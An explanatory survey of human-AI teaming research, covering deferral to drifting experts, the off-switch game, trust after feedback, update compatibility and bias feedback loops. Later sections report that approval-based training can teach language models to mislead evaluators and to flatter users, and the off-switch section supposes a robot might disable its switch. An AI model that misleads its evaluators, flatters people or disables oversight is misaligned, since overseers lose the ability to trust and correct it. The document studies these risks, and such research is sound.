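If the classifier gives its reading of an X-ray a 70% chance of being right, the system should pass the X-ray to the radiologist when she is right on 80% of similar X-rays, but not when she is tired at the end of the day and right on only 65%.

Most such systems are designed on the assumption that the person's accuracy never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick dropped this assumption in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). They trained a system to classify photographs of animals and vehicles or hand them to a simulated person. The simulated people's accuracy changed as that of three real annotators had during a session. The table shows the share of photographs that the system and the simulated person together classified correctly.

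| Annotator | System that assumes constant accuracy | System that tracks changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The system that tracked changes also beat both the classifier and the simulated person working alone, so it achieved complementarity. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains from tracking were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The 0.8-point gain could be due to chance, because each annotator gave only 200 answers.

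Most of the benefit came from knowing in advance when each annotator tended to do worse. Without any feedback on whether the annotator's latest answers were right, the system lost at most 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person departed from the usual pattern. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops giving cases to someone who is tired, it can't detect that she has recovered.

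Handing over a case also wastes information when the machine and the person each have facts the other lacks. Suppose a drug helps patients who have exactly one of two genes, and half of all patients have each gene. The machine has data on the first gene and the doctor has data on the second. Each alone can only guess, so a system that chooses between their answers is right half the time, but combining the two facts would always give the right answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a formal example of this kind, in which asking the expert for the missing fact works better than asking for a decision.

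Another difficulty is that the choice of which cases to hand to people can change how well they judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that systems often hand over an unusual mix of cases. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods handed over about 10% of all cases but 38–48% of those in the rarer class.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them how many of each to expect or whether their answers were right. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, people classified only 62% of the smooth ones correctly but 86% of the others, which works out to calling about 57% of all the images smooth. The researchers suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the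 same answer, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

A rejector trained on people's answers to an ordinary mix of cases could therefore overestimate how well people will do on the cases it sends them. Telling people what mix to expect might help, but the study didn't test this.

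## When people and machines keep learning from each other

Most experiments on people and machines keep one of the two from changing. In everyday use, a person adjusts to a machine while its developers retrain it on her corrections and ratings, so each learns from behaviour it has already influenced.

### How far a machine should defer

A machine may have reason to resist a person's correction, because the person may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

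Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks someone who never misjudges, she allows only good actions, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- If it asks someone who misjudges with probability *p*, the expected value is 7(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 7 − 10*p*.

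Asking is better than acting only if *p*, the person's chance of error, is below 0.3, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that leans towards acting should ask only people who err less often than it does. If the robot is 99% sure, the person must err less than once in 100 decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always chooses what is best for her, a robot does at least as well by letting her decide whether to switch it off as by acting immediately. It does better by waiting if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision to switch it off is evidence that the action would be bad, whereas a lightning strike that disabled the robot would not be. This reason to wait disappears when the person is unreliable or the robot is already certain whether the action is good. For example, they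 say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

A person can be more useful than her average error rate suggests, because people may err less when more is at stake. Suppose the machine's action is worth ±1 in half of cases and ±19 in the other half, with the same 0.7 chance of being good. Acting without asking her still yields 4 on average. If she misjudges half of the small cases and a fifth of the large ones, she errs 35% of the time. Asking her would yield 7 if she never erred, but her errors lose 0.25 in the small cases and 1.9 in the large ones, which leaves 7 − 0.25 − 1.9 = 4.85.

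Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what a person wants, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

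In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from the many orders she gives it. They proved that if the robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better if she sometimes gives poor orders. All of the gain comes from the times it disobeys, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her.

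A robot's model of the person it works for can be wrong, and how much this matters depends on the mistake. If the robot estimates her preferences by maximum likelihood, a common method, the wrong value for her rationality parameter β doesn't change its actions, because the mistake rescales all of its estimates equally and leaves their order unchanged. Overlooking something she cares about is more serious. Suppose she sends the robot the long way round because its motors would wake the baby. If its model leaves out noise, the robot treats the order as a mistake because the route is longer, and goes past the nursery. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

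Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect gaps in a robot's model of what people want. A robot that infers preferences by maximum likelihood should agree with almost any first order, because some set of preferences usually makes that order the best one. If the robot would often have refused first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey. This check helped in their simulations, but the simulated people made only random errors, not systematic ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

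In the off-switch game, misjudging how often a person errs can also reduce the robot's payoff. Suppose she errs 10% of the time but the robot estimates 40%. It acts alone and gets 4, when asking would have got it 6. The opposite mistake reduces the payoff by only 1 and is easier to discover, because asking gives the robot new evidence about her judgement that it would never get by always acting alone. It therefore makes sense to ask sometimes even when the calculation favours acting alone.

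Language models can have the opposite fault. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4–11% of their answers, although the question contains no information about the right answer. If a model agrees with a person whether or not she is right, its agreement isn't evidence that she has corrected a mistake.

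### How correcting a system affects trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who gave feedback to a simulated image-recognition system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. People might therefore abandon a system just as their feedback is starting to improve it.

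*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports three further experiments by the same researchers. In all three, the system was right 80% of the time and never learned from anyone, although the researchers told many participants that it did. In the first experiment, everyone marked the system's results as right or wrong, and some also redrew the boxes it had placed around faces. In the other two, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced it. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the system's choice of subject, and some also edited the list of words, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion.

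| Experiment | People | Task | Perceived accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Finding faces | Fell |
| 2 | 144 | Sorting texts | Rose |
| 3 | 94 | Sorting texts, in varied order | Rose |

According to the paper's abstract, feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. The first experiment only weakly supports this. People who redrew boxes were more inclined than the others to think the system had changed for the worse, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their estimates of its accuracy. The stronger claim rests on the 2020 study, which also supplied data for two of the four groups in the first experiment. In the text experiments, the kind of feedback made no detectable difference.

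Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing obvious mistakes makes them memorable, while editing a list of words feels more like shaping the system to one's own thinking. But the rise in perceived accuracy can't depend on editing, since it also occurred among people who gave no feedback. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the text system showed what had influenced its answers.

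A clearer result is that people saw a trend in a system that wasn't changing. Testing the system on the same cases before and after correcting it is a better way to find out whether the corrections are working than relying on an impression.

### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

An update that makes a machine more accurate can still hurt the team if it changes which cases the machine gets wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

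They tested this with Marvin's assembly-line game, where workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers earned more than they would have with the old version if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, they earned less than with the old version while they learned its new pattern of errors.

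The payoffs show why. A worker who knows which 20% of objects Marvin gets wrong earns 4 cents on each of the other 80%, or 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose a new version errs on 15%, all of them objects the old version got right. If she keeps her old rule, she accepts right advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%, and earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. That is 3 cents less than before the update. Once she learns the new pattern, she earns 3.4 cents per object, or 0.2 cents more than before the update, so she needs 15 objects at the new rate to make up for each one she judged by the old rule.

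Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In this example, the score is 65/80, or 81%. At 100%, the new version makes no new errors, so a user can keep trusting it wherever she was right to trust the old one.

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure a high score. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models improved every time, but their compatibility scores were only 40–76%. Counting new errors more heavily in training raised the scores:

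training penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ordinary penalty on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. The first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only a little, but further gains reduce it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored this method to individual users, and the benefits varied widely. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) proposes training a model to improve the results it and its user achieve together, even if this makes the model itself less accurate.

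### Small biases that return larger

A machine can also learn a person's bias and pass it on to others. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

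The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct labels except for a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave it random labels with the same tilt, it classified every set of faces as sad. If the faces do not help predict the labels, the best strategy is to always choose the more common label.

The researchers then showed the network's answers to 50 new people. Each person judged a set of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. People's first answers, given before they saw the network's, became more biased over time. In a comparison group, people saw answers from other people who had learned from the original participants. In two more groups, the researchers mislabelled the source of the answers.

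| Real source | Source people believed in | "More sad" in first answers, first to last block | Switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| Person | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| Person | Person | No significant change | 11% |

Both the AI's stronger bias and its label contributed to the drift. Answering first did not protect people, because they had learned the bias from earlier rounds. Cognitive forcing can stop advice from anchoring the current judgement, but it can't undo a bias learned from earlier advice.

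People can learn accuracy from a machine in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

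Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. They then had 100 people repeatedly choose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After seeing the generated pictures, people chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

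The experiments cover only one round of the feedback loop. The researchers did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so their "snowball effect" is an extrapolation. They also don't know how long the learned bias lasts.

### When approval rewards persuasion

Chatbot developers often train models on people's approval, so a mistake that raters fail to notice can earn a reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on reading questions and programming problems. After the models were trained, people approved their answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer.

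These figures are probably too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that training cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, but could still earn rewards by sounding convincing.

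When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages in one version of the reading task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when whoever gives it can't check the answer.

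Training a model on people's approval can also teach it to flatter them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and others in which flattering responses increased people's trust in the AI and their dependence on it. Flattery can therefore lead people to check the model less and approve of it more.

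One remedy is to collect ratings after people learn what the advice led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the advice was rated immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models qualified when none did. When a language model instead simulated the result of each purchase before the rating, satisfaction and real value both rose. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

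The method works because the simulated result doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggerating doesn't earn the chatbot a higher reward. A simulator with wrong facts could still train the chatbot to make mistakes, but wouldn't reward it for hiding them.

### When errors shrink and when they grow

Mutual adaptation works best when the person can easily tell whether it has succeeded. For example, someone who dictates letters may learn to pause between sentences while the program learns her accent. She can see at once whether the program has typed what she said, and any habits that lead to the right text are good enough.

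When mistakes are harder to see, the outcome depends on how strongly each side influences the other and how much outside evidence they get. Suppose a person's judgements are off by *e*, and a machine trained on them is off by *g* × *e*. She then moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the machine, while outside evidence, such as ground-truth feedback, removes a fraction *c* of her original bias:

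new *e* = *e* × (1 + *a*(*g* − 1) − *c*)

Her bias grows if *a*(*g* − 1) is greater than *c*. In the experiment with faces, a bias of 3 points became 15 in the network, so *g* was about 5. With that *g*, if she moves a tenth of the way towards the machine each round, outside evidence must remove 40% of her bias per round to keep it steady. If the machine copies her bias without enlarging it, any outside evidence will reduce the bias, but without it she and the machine will agree and her bias will stay the same.

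This model is crude, since *g* must fall as the bias approaches its maximum, but it suggests where to intervene. More consistent labels would reduce *g*. Developers could also keep a set of judgements from people who have never seen the machine's answers, and train on those. The machine would then no longer learn from its own influence on people, though it would still learn the bias they started with.

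Timing matters too, because both sides may correct the same fault. Suppose a car's lane-keeping drifts 20 cm to the right, and its driver learns to steer 20 cm to the left. If an update removes the drift, her habit will put the car 20 cm too far left. A system that treats her steering as a correction might then learn to drift left. The developer could avoid this by telling her about the update and waiting for her to adjust before using her steering as training data.
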